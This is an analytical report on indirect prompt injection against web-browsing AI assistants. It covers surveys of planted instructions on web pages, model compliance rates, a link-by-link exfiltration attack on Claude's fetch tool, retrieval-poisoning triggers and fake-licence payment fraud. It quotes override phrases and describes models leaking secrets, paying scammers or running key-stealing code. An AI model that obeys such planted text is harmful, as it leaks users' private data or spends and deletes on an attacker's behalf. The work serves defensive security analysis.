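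The numbers are rough because all ten attempts ran in one conversation, where each could influence the next. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests continued. The scoring may also understate the danger. Except in the silent attack, an attempt counted only if the assistant repeated the result in its answer, so a model that deleted a record without mentioning it would have scored zero.

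When the planted review worked, the assistant showed administrators' addresses and phone numbers to the user who had asked about a concert, not to the attacker. To collect this data, the attacker would also need a way to send it out, such as a further request to a server they controlled, though deleting a record would not require this step.

Asking the user to approve each fetch is a weak substitute for checking the destination. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. One was in Aider, which asks the user to confirm before it opens a link. Once the user agreed, Aider requested the metadata address without checking where the link led. Even a careful user can't tell from a link whether its domain name resolves to a private address or whether the site will redirect the request.

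Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself where it can. The council's model could pass on the words "garden waste", and ordinary code would look up the page in a fixed list. A hostile page might then make the assistant open the wrong council page, but it couldn't make the assistant send a request to an internal server.

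## Instructions found in public web pages

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. To find out what other people plant in web pages, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text written to take control of a language model. Most of the text they found was crude, and much of it came from site owners who wanted AI systems to leave their pages alone.

### How the survey worked

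Khodayari and colleagues drew mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts, or named servers. A crawler that follows links can miss servers that nobody links to, so they also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by numeric address. This added 3,346 saved responses.

The researchers collected phrases from research papers, blog posts and published demonstrations, then created variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions". The resulting 3,963 phrases matched 31,206 passages. Many were harmless, because articles explaining prompt injection usually quote an example. Two reviewers went through the matches, often in groups of near-identical passages, and kept the 15,387 (about half) that worked as instructions to an automated reader.

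The reviewers did not check matches in the headers that a server sends ahead of each page, and counted them all as genuine. Headers supplied 7,887 of the 15,387 instructions, so more than half of the total depends on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since people don't write tutorials in headers.

The total is a lower bound, because the search could miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. The search phrases also affect one of the survey's main findings, that 99 percent of the instructions try to replace the model's current task. Many of the phrases were variants of "ignore previous instructions", so the search was bound to find mostly instructions of that kind. A page that politely gave AI readers a false rule would probably not have matched.

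### How common they are

Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common these instructions are, because the other two services returned nothing but matches. In Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. An assistant that opened pages at random would rarely meet one, but assistants open pages that rank well in a search, and an attacker can try to raise a page's ranking.

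Those pages belonged to just 285 hosts, and many of them repeated the same text. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical wordings into templates, and 54 templates covered 95 percent of all the instructions. The most common, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Those counts almost exactly match the counts for a header named X-LLM, so this is probably one header copied across about a thousand servers. If so, it accounts for half of the 2,042 hosts in the combined survey, and far fewer people are planting instructions than there are hosts.

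Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also saw the same templates on different domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Copying would produce the same pattern, since anyone can paste a line from a blog post into their own site. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

Many of the instructions are old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66 percent of the copies from a year before already contained an instruction. This method starts with pages that still had one in October 2025, so it can't show how many others had been removed by then. A later check suggests more turnover. About a third of the instructions in the body of web pages had disappeared by January 2026, in some cases because a job advert had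 closed or a form had changed.

### What the instructions are for

The reviewers sorted the instructions by purpose. Many instructions had more than one, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protection of content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
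| Detection of bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something unrelated |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Nearly all the disruptive instructions are meant to make the model produce useless output. A more dangerous group of 157 contains commands, some meant to delete files or database tables. These commands can do damage only if the model has a tool that will run them. Promotional instructions include demands for citations and favourable reviews, and 48 attempts to make recruitment software prefer a particular candidate.

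The 13 attempts at data theft are few, but they come only from public pages. Common Crawl doesn't cover most pages behind a login, where customer-support assistants with access to private records often work. It would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI visitors, a practice called cloaking.

Google reached a similar result with a different method. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found a small number of attempts at data theft, and the example they published was a site owner's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

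Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the best evidence of a trend, since the other scans each cover a single crawl, but Google published no underlying counts. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would give the same percentage. Google's post documents planted instructions but does not identify any agent that obeyed one, although AI News (2026) claimed in its report on the scan that web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents.

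In the survey, site operators planted 78 percent of the instructions, and people who post material such as job adverts on someone else's platform planted another 20 percent. Comments and similar user contributions made up only 1.4 percent. A council assistant that could open only the council's own website would therefore avoid most of the planted instructions. Instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, although job sites and shops had higher rates even there.

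### Site owners who plant instructions in self-defence

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may open. Compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems don't always comply. Some owners now put their objections where a language model will read them.

Many of these owners want to keep personal details or copyrighted work out of training data. Others want to know whether they are dealing with a machine. One job advert told AI assistants to begin the application by admitting to being a bot, and asked human readers to ignore the line. The survey also found 598 honeypots, traps that tell an agent to do something that reveals it is a machine. One told the agent to request a page and supply its model name and the answer to a sum.

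Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the same people often do both. The host counts in the table overlap so much that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both kinds of instruction. Most hosts had only one instruction, so a single text must often have received both labels. One example contains a demand for random numbers, followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Much of the "offensive" total is therefore protest against scraping.

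Whether these instructions are attacks depends partly on whose interests count. The owner is writing on their own page, for a visitor they didn't invite, after the polite method has failed. An employer who asks bots to identify themselves takes nothing from anyone. But the owner is using an attacker's technique, which tries to override what the user asked for, usually in text the user can't see, and it affects more people than the owner has in mind. Most of these instructions target crawlers that collect data in bulk, but an assistant reading the page for one person receives them too. If the council's web supplier added the random-numbers line to keep scrapers away, a resident who asked about garden waste could get a meaningless answer, as could a blind resident who relies on an assistant to read pages aloud.

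An instruction's effect on the user is a better test of whether it is an attack than the page owner's motive. A request not to train on a page is a statement of terms, not an attack. A command to delete the user's files is an attack even if its author only wants to protect a blog. Demands for useless output fall in between. They usually only leave the user without an answer, but a user who believed a false number could lose money.

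Google found a site owner's instruction that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. A fetch tool with no limit on downloads, such as the AWS sample, would be easy to stall this way.

### Ordinary text for AI readers

Most web content addressed to machines is harmless and some of it is useful, so a fetch tool can't just discard it all. Google found site authors asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. It found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems. On 7,271 of them, the header pointed to another resource, most often a file called llms.txt. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

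That is far fewer than the 1,648 hosts that Khodayari and colleagues found with instructions in their headers, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan. Their Common Crawl sample was more than five times as large as Andrews's and included only 179 hosts where the operator had planted an instruction anywhere, so the two results are roughly compatible.

The llms.txt file is a proposed standard that gives language models a short guide to a website. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, about two thirds of them generated from templates. Mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, appeared in 3,793 files, and 102 contained promotional instructions. Ten matched the patterns of a classic injection, but Common Crawl's researchers read those ten and judged only four to be genuine. All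 four seemed to come from technically skilled people making a joke or a point.

Even a harmless pointer gives the model an address that an outsider chose, so a fetch tool should check it like any other link.

### Which hidden text reaches the model

About 87 percent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Most were in places that browsers never display. For the rest, the researchers loaded each page in an automated browser and checked whether the text was visible. They found 2,703 hidden instructions and 236 visible ones. The others were gone or were on pages that no longer loaded. The most common way to hide text was to make it nearly the same colour as its background. Other ways were to cover it with another element, place it outside the visible area or shrink it to almost nothing.

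The colour test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many people can read text that narrowly fails this standard, so some of the 2,703 were probably legible. This makes little difference to the overall figure, because four fifths of the invisible instructions were in headers and other places that no visitor would see.

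Whether an instruction reaches the model also depends on where it is on the page. The last column of the table below assumes a fetch tool like the AWS sample, which deletes scripts and extracts the remaining text.

| Location | Instructions | Share | Survives text extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | No |
| Elements in the page body | 4,608 | 30% | Usually, even if hidden |
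| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | 13% | Usually not |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Only page titles |

A plain-text tool would therefore block roughly 70 percent of these instructions as a side effect. The remaining 30 percent are a greater concern, because extracting the text removes the evidence that someone hid them.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test using a fake council page about bin collections. Saxton published the page with an annual charge of £52 and six instructions for AI assistants, placed in an HTML comment, an image description, a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element, and a note visible to visitors. Converting the page to text removed the comment and the image description. The other four instructions reached the model looking just like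 the collection days, including one to say the service was free.

A fetch tool could instead load the page in a browser and pass on only what a visitor would see. That should have removed three of Saxton's four surviving instructions and left the visible note. Khodayari and colleagues also suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. But ordinary pages hide a lot of text for good reasons, including menu items that appear on a click and labels for screen readers, so a tool that flagged all hidden text would raise far too many alarms. Dropping the text without a warning would be easier but would lose some useful content.

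### How often models follow them

A planted instruction does no harm if the model ignores it. Sewani's report for Forcepoint, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes AI agents executing such text "as legitimate commands". Khodayari and colleagues found that this was uncommon when they asked 13 models to summarise pages containing planted instructions. They used 100 differently worded instructions from their survey, and the models complied in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6 percent.

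The researchers gave every model each page in four forms: plain text, the HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a snapshot, which is a structured description of the page as a browser displays it. They extracted the plain text with Beautiful Soup, the library that the AWS sample uses. They checked every answer by hand.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
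|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The failures occurred because HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some pages didn't fit in a model's context window. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low compliance rates for these two forms partly reflect models that failed to answer. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate only to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for raw responses, both still well below plain text. This comparison is imperfect because small models failed most often and were also the most likely to comply.

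Khodayari and colleagues think HTML helps because it lets the model see that a sentence is inside a comment or a hidden element. This is plausible, but the trials don't isolate that effect, because HTML also surrounds the instruction with far more text and a snapshot may leave out some hidden text. Extracting plain text may also have removed some instructions, so the model may have followed more than 3.9 percent of those that reached it.

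Compliance also varied by model. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied in 4.2 percent of all trials and in 8 percent of those with plain text. Large open models complied in 1.2 percent, while medium-sized and closed models complied in 0.6 percent, so larger models weren't always more resistant. The only closed models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, so the trials included no Claude or Gemini model.

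Models often ignored an instruction without mentioning it. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25 percent of trials and the small models in 5 percent. In six trials, a model recognised the instruction and followed it anyway. For example, one model switched to German, and another warned about the page while returning the output the instruction specified. A developer therefore can't treat a model's warning as proof that it ignored the instruction.

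These trials tested only one step of an assistant's work. The models had no tools, so they could not carry out an instruction to send an email or open another page, and the researchers measured only changes in the summary. They note that a full agent could be more or less vulnerable. They also gave each wording equal weight, however often it appears on the web, so 1.6 percent is not the chance that a randomly chosen planted page would succeed. The trials used instructions that people had already published, mostly without adapting them to any model, and skilled attackers can do far better.

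### Agents that can act

Saxton's test also included an assistant that could run commands, write files and send email. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through this more powerful agent. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions they had received as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then confirmed that there were no new files, tasks, emails or agents. The test covered one page and three runs on a home system that uses Anthropic's Claude Code, and Saxton doesn't rely on the result. Instead, once the assistant has read a page, a program outside the model blocks any action that writes, sends or runs something.

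Andrews also tested Claude Code, using instructions in headers. The model could see these headers during an everyday task such as checking whether a site was working. By default, the three Claude models she tried noticed the instructions and didn't act on them. But they complied in 7 of the 9 runs in which the user had asked them to do as the site directed. A developer could easily give a site that authority by accident. A harmless-sounding instruction such as "follow the steps on the council's website to book a collection" makes it harder for the model to refuse whatever else the page tells it to do.

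The clearest case of attempted fraud comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler. It describes a site that posed as the documentation for a Python library. The site's creators placed text outside the visible area, and repeated it in the structured data, to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and direct them to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. They filled the site with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library would find it. They also had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites.

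Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and tested it on the page with 26 models, in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page could therefore defraud an agent, but the test doesn't show how much the hidden text contributed, because the visible page offered human developers the same fake licence and Zscaler reports no comparison with the hidden text removed.

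Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", which goes beyond its evidence. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received payments, but none for the small sum that the site requested, as SC Media also reports. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the price may have been set low to stay within an agent's spending limit. The test agent had no spending limit, so Zscaler couldn't use it to check this.

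A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models that it was the official address. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other page. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. The AWS sample's search function could remove that protection if a long fake page left no room for the real one.

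## How Claude's fetch tool leaked private details through web addresses

Only 13 of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to steal data. In *The Memory Heist* (2026), the software developer Ayush Paul demonstrated such a theft with Claude, whose fetch tool had a rule meant to prevent it.

### What an address gives away

Claude's fetch tool makes only GET requests, the type a browser normally sends to read a page. It can't upload a file or post a comment, but the site's owner still learns which address it opened. The server needs the address to return the page, and most servers also log it. Anthropic warns developers that publishers may keep any parameters in that address, the extra details that often follow a question mark.

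Suppose the resident has told the assistant that they claim a disability benefit, because the council gives claimants a discount on garden waste collection. A hostile page could contain instructions for the model to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with the resident's name and the name of the benefit. The attacker's server logs the requested address, so the attacker gets the information even if no page exists there and the server returns an error. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data out of a system to someone who should not have it.

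*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Claude's chat app met all three because it remembered past conversations, read web pages, and sent an address to someone else's server with each fetch. Willison adds that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also carry data out.

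Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison names more than a dozen products that have had such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He reports that the companies fixed almost all of the leaks quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took. The ability to send data out is often the easiest condition to remove, because an assistant that can't read outside text or use private data is much less useful, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hostile instructions.

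### Agents with no check on addresses

The three conditions make a leak possible, but its likelihood depends on the model. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, using an agent that could search a company's internal documents and fetch text from websites. The documents contained a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post, in white text on a white background, and asked the agent to summarise the post. The instructions told the agent to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server as part of a web address.

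The researchers used 89 attack texts, each in 12 forms. One form was the unaltered original, and the others included a Hindi translation and versions disguised with emoji or encoded in binary. They tried each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on each of 28 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not given | 72.4% |
| Mercury | Not given | 29.1% |
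| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 8.2% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70 billion | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 billion | 1.9% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 billion | 0.1% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 117 billion | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 0.0% |

On average, the 28 models leaked the secret in about 7.5 percent of attempts, but Grok 4 accounted for a third of the leaks. Fifteen models leaked it in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, and six of those never did. Size made no consistent difference. The larger Qwen3 model leaked much more often than the smaller one, while the larger Hermes model leaked much less often. Rall and colleagues think training matters more, and note that OpenAI trains its models to give text from tools less authority than the developer's instructions. OpenAI's models did well, which is consistent with that explanation,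 but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the training.

A low score doesn't prove that a model resisted the attack, because a weak model may have failed to complete the several steps required. This probably explains why most disguises made the attack less successful. The unaltered texts worked in more than 12 percent of attempts, more often than any disguised form, and no model decoded the binary.

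The researchers made the attack easier by sending the agent straight to the hostile page, but harder in that a real attacker could try more than once. Some of the most successful attack texts had been public since at least 2023, so in 2025 several developers still hadn't trained their models to resist well-known attacks. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the weakness in the agent's design doesn't depend on the model's age, because the fetch tool opened any address the model wrote and the model's judgement was the only safeguard.

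### Anthropic's address rule

When Anthropic released its fetch tool to developers in September 2025, it did not allow Claude to construct addresses. The tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in a message from the user, in the result of a tool that the developer runs, or in the result of an earlier web search or fetch. Ordinary software outside the model makes this check, so instructions on a hostile page can't override it.

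The rule would have stopped every successful attack in the experiment by Rall and colleagues. Whoever plants the instructions doesn't know the secret, so they can only supply the first part of the address and tell the model to add the rest. The finished address hasn't appeared in the conversation, so the tool won't open it. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, tested Anthropic's consumer app and found the same limit there.

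Willison also noticed that many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into the user's message, which makes the tool treat any address in that text as if the user had supplied it. Fetching a single address planted by an attacker reveals little, because the attacker wrote it without knowing the secret, but if there are several, the model's choice among them can reveal more because it may depend on the secret.

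Anthropic acknowledged from the start that some risk remained. It recommended the tool only for trusted settings or for data that isn't sensitive. Developers worried about leaks could limit the number of fetches, restrict the tool to certain sites or turn it off.

### Spelling a name with links

Paul tested Claude's everyday chat assistant, which receives a summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of each new one and can search the full history with a separate tool. Paul first asked Claude to open an address that ended in Paul's name, but the fetch tool blocked the request. Paul then found that the tool would open any link on a page it had already fetched, so whoever wrote that page could choose which addresses the tool would open.

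A site can't link to every possible name, so Paul built one whose home page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each of those links led to another page of letters. When Paul asked Claude to spell out the name, the server's log showed the address growing by one character at a time until it ended in "ayush-paul". The tool opened each address because it was a link on the previous page, not one Claude had composed.

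In that trial Claude was doing what its user had asked, so Paul still had to show that a page could cause the same behaviour without the user's knowledge. Simple planted instructions worked unreliably, and a story about a loyalty scheme was too contrived. The version that worked was made to look like a coffee shop's website protected by Cloudflare, a company that many real websites use to keep out bots. It presented the spelling as an identity check for AI assistants. The site showed this check only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*).

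The attack therefore got past two protections. The address rule failed because it covered who had written an address but not what the choice of address could reveal. The model's resistance to hostile text failed because the request resembled a normal part of browsing. None of the 1,068 attacks tested by Rall and colleagues had worked on Claude Sonnet 4, but those were mostly old and blunt, whereas Paul kept changing his story until a version worked.

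### How much a choice of link can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits. One choice among 26 links therefore carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

Spelling a five-letter name takes five fetches after the home page. Together, these fetches carry about 23.5 bits, enough to identify one of 26⁵ = 11,881,376 letter combinations. A single page would need almost 12 million links to offer every combination, but splitting the choice into five steps reduces this to 26 links per page.

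The same calculation works for other secrets if the page assigns a meaning to each link. The last column of the table below gives the number of fetches needed with 26 links per page.

| Secret | Possible values | Bits | Fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone receives a benefit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Month of birth | 12 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 | 3 |
| Date of birth within a century | 36,525 | 15.2 | 4 |
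| Five-letter name | 11,881,376 | 23.5 | 5 |

Paul's pages also had a link for a hyphen, which raises the figure to about 4.75 bits per fetch. *The Read-Only Lie*, a post by the blogger dyb, estimates that the whole leak took about 30 fetches and carried about 143 bits.

The address rule did slow the attack. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters, so a single request could have carried around 200 letters of private text if the rule hadn't existed. Under the rule, sending that text would have taken around 200 fetches. That would hinder someone trying to steal a long document, but names, dates and PINs are short enough to leak one character at a time.

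A limit on fetches helps too, although the developer version of the tool has none by default. A limit of five would have stopped Paul's leak at "ayus", because the home page uses the first fetch. A site can still extract more data within the same limit by offering more than 26 links per page, but each doubling of the number of links adds only one bit per fetch.

The method can extract more than names. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a repeat of the attack that used 37 symbols per page and extracted an API key (a password used by software) from a test agent. The lab had told the agent to obey web pages.

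### What leaked

Paul's site obtained Paul's full name, employer and home city. The conversation gave no sign of the leak, and the details appeared only in the server's log. Because the demonstration used Paul's own account, it shows that the leak was possible but not how often the page would have worked on other people.

The home city is the most worrying of the three because Claude inferred it. According to White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026), Claude had information that Paul had started a school hackathon called Queen City Hacks, and Queen City is a nickname for Charlotte, North Carolina. A user who found no home city in the assistant's memory could still have had it leaked. A filter that searches outgoing requests for stored private details may also miss one that the model has inferred.

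### Anthropic's fix and its cost

Paul reported the flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding security problems. Willison writes that Anthropic paid nothing, saying it had already found the problem itself. Anthropic then stopped the chat assistant's fetch tool from following links on the pages it fetches. The tool can still open addresses that the user provides or that a web search returns.

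Anthropic's documentation had listed links from fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses since the tool's release. The software was therefore working as described, and testing whether it followed the rule would not have revealed the flaw. Finding it required asking what an attacker could do without breaking the rule.

Developers who use the tool in their own products get a different default. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a recent Chinese version of the developer documentation, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source. A new setting lets developers exclude them, but a council that built its assistant with this tool would have to know about it and change it.

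The same document describes another way around the rule. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code, Claude can write a program that prints an address. The address then appears in a tool result, so by default the fetch tool will open it, even though Claude composed it. An error message that quotes Claude's text has the same effect. Developers can exclude the results of a particular tool, or of all the tools they run themselves.

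The fetch tool now also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or API key, unless the user or the developer's instructions supplied it. This protects some of the most valuable secrets, but it would not have protected Paul's name or home city, which look like ordinary words in an address.

The fix makes the assistant less useful. If the council's garden waste page links to a PDF of the new fees, Claude can read the page but can't follow the link. The resident has to paste in the PDF's address, or Claude has to find the file through a search, which may not have indexed it. The same problem occurs with long technical manuals and lists that continue over several pages. Many people would accept this in an assistant that remembers their private conversations, but the restriction does more harm than good in one that has no private data to leak.

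dyb suggests letting the assistant follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. This would restore much of the convenience and would protect a user whose assistant came across a hostile site during a search. It would do nothing for a user who had been persuaded to send the assistant to the site, for example by a friend's recommendation of a coffee shop.

dyb also proposes watching for a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. That would have caught Paul's site, but an attacker could arrange the links differently, and dyb acknowledges that ordinary multi-page documents can produce similar patterns.

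A fixed list of permitted sites would suit the council better. An assistant that can open only the council's own website can safely follow links there, because an attacker can't normally read the council's server logs. Willison considers such a list much stronger than the address rule, but warns that it is hard to be sure a permitted site can't pass data to an attacker. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on another Anthropic product that sent files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the permitted list.

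### Smaller channels

The fix still lets the model choose the words of its search queries. A query goes to a search company, and the attacker usually can't see it, so it is less dangerous than a request to the attacker's server. It isn't completely safe, since Trail of Bits leaked data from AI browsers through Google searches. Even without an attacker, a query that combined the resident's name with the benefit would give the search company information it didn't need.

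The assistant's choice among search results could also leak information. The tool is allowed to open any address that a search returns, so an attacker who owned two of the results could learn one bit from which page the assistant opened, or about 3.3 bits by owning all ten results on a page. This is an inference from the rule, and the method would be much harder to use than the one on Paul's site. The attacker would have to get the pages into the search index beforehand and make them rank for a query that the model writes, whereas Paul's server could create new pages on demand.

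dyb lists further signals, including the timing, order and number of requests. Computer scientists call these covert channels, meaning routes that carry information although nobody designed them to. dyb argues that they multiply as an assistant gains tools, so fixing them one at a time can't keep up. There is something to this, but the channels differ greatly in value. The attacker has to be able to observe the signal, persuade the model to produce it and collect enough of it to matter. Caching makes this harder, because a page that the tool already has in storage may cause no new request to the attacker's server.

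An attacker can more practically obtain private details through the assistant's answer. The address rule applies only to the fetch tool, not to the answer, so an attacker could put instructions on a web page telling the model to include a link with private details in the link's address. Clicking the link would send those details to the attacker. If the application automatically loads images from any site, an image address can do the same without a click. A developer can prevent this by blocking images from unknown sites and showing a link's full address before it opens, although few users will read a long address closely enough to notice their home city in it.

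## Getting a planted page in front of the model

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers delivered the hostile page to the model themselves. Rall and colleagues, for example, sent their agent straight to the blog post containing the instructions. But an attacker on the open web has to get the page chosen. If the resident asks about garden waste and the search returns only the council's page and a local newspaper, a hostile page elsewhere has no effect.

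### Winning a place in the results

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search system would return a planted text when a user asks an ordinary question. They studied embedding search, a common way to search document collections. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The system converts the question in the same way and scores each document by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In these tests, the system passed the five highest-scoring documents to the language model.

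A planted text therefore has to outscore the fifth-best genuine document. A bare command to the model can't, because it is unrelated to the question. When Chang and colleagues added such a command to 11 public collections, the search never returned it.

An attacker can divide the planted text into an attack fragment, which contains the instructions, and a trigger fragment, a short string of tokens that raises the text's retrieval score. A program finds the trigger by sending many candidates to the embedding model and focusing on the kinds that score best. The attacker must guess the question but doesn't need to see the other documents or the inside of the embedding model. On OpenAI's embedding service, finding a trigger cost about $0.21 per question.

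The collections ranged from 26,000 scientific abstracts to 8.8 million web passages. The researchers took 100 questions from each and planted one text per question. In seven collections, a trigger of five to ten tokens put almost every planted text in the top five results. In two harder collections, triggers of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. An older trick, copying the user's question into the planted text, succeeded only about 20 percent of the time on one of those two. On a collection of financial questions, the trigger method worked almost perfectly against all eight embedding models tested, including commercial ones.

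The size of a collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded, but competition from genuine documents did. In the web passages, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed. A collection with a dozen good documents on garden waste charges would therefore be harder to attack than one with a single fee schedule.

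Chang and colleagues also tried three defences at the search stage: rewording the question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random tokens. Rewording usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and didn't lower it at all when the attacker had prepared for several wordings. The filter failed once the researchers adapted the planted text to it, and masking left enough of the trigger for the attack to work.

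In the most alarming test, an assistant built on GPT-4o answered questions about an employee's inbox from the public archive of Enron's emails. One planted email contained instructions to run code that would send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. A single agent complied in 2 to 4 percent of attempts, but a team of agents complied in 72 to 80 percent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate. They also rewrote the instructions for the team, so the higher rate may not be due to the use of a team alone. In the team test, copying the user's question into the email was enough to get the email retrieved every time, so the attack didn't depend on the new trigger.

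### How far a test collection resembles the web

The experiment is a good model of an inbox or a shared document store, where anything that arrives becomes searchable. On the web, a search engine first has to find and index a page. It also ranks pages using other evidence, such as links from other sites and exact matches with the user's words. Chang and colleagues didn't attack a live search service, and they acknowledge that they didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results.

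The attacker may not know which embedding model a service uses. A trigger made with a small Qwen model got the planted text retrieved only 10 percent of the time when tested on OpenAI's model. Triggers made with OpenAI's model worked better elsewhere, getting the text retrieved 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested.

In another respect, the web is easier for attackers. They can hide a command inside a useful page, such as one about garden waste collection, instead of planting the command alone. A search engine may then return the page for its useful content.

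Later studies have mostly not tested whether a planted page would rank in search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that the search engine returns the attacker's page. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) inserts fake content into saved results from real searches, which avoids polluting the web but can't show whether the fake content would have ranked.

### False pages with no instructions

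A false page can mislead an assistant without giving it instructions. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. A data void is a subject with little or no reliable information on the web. The researchers invented 56 harmless falsehoods about such subjects and published one page for each. One page claimed to explain why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, citing a made-up professor and study.

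Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each falsehood in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers. How often it appeared depended mostly on where the page was.

| Site that hosted the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old, already indexed | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
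| New, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 15 pages that nobody submitted never appeared, so retrieval is a real barrier. But getting past it took only a free hosting account and a form on Google's website. None of the pages needed an optimised trigger, because they had almost no competition.

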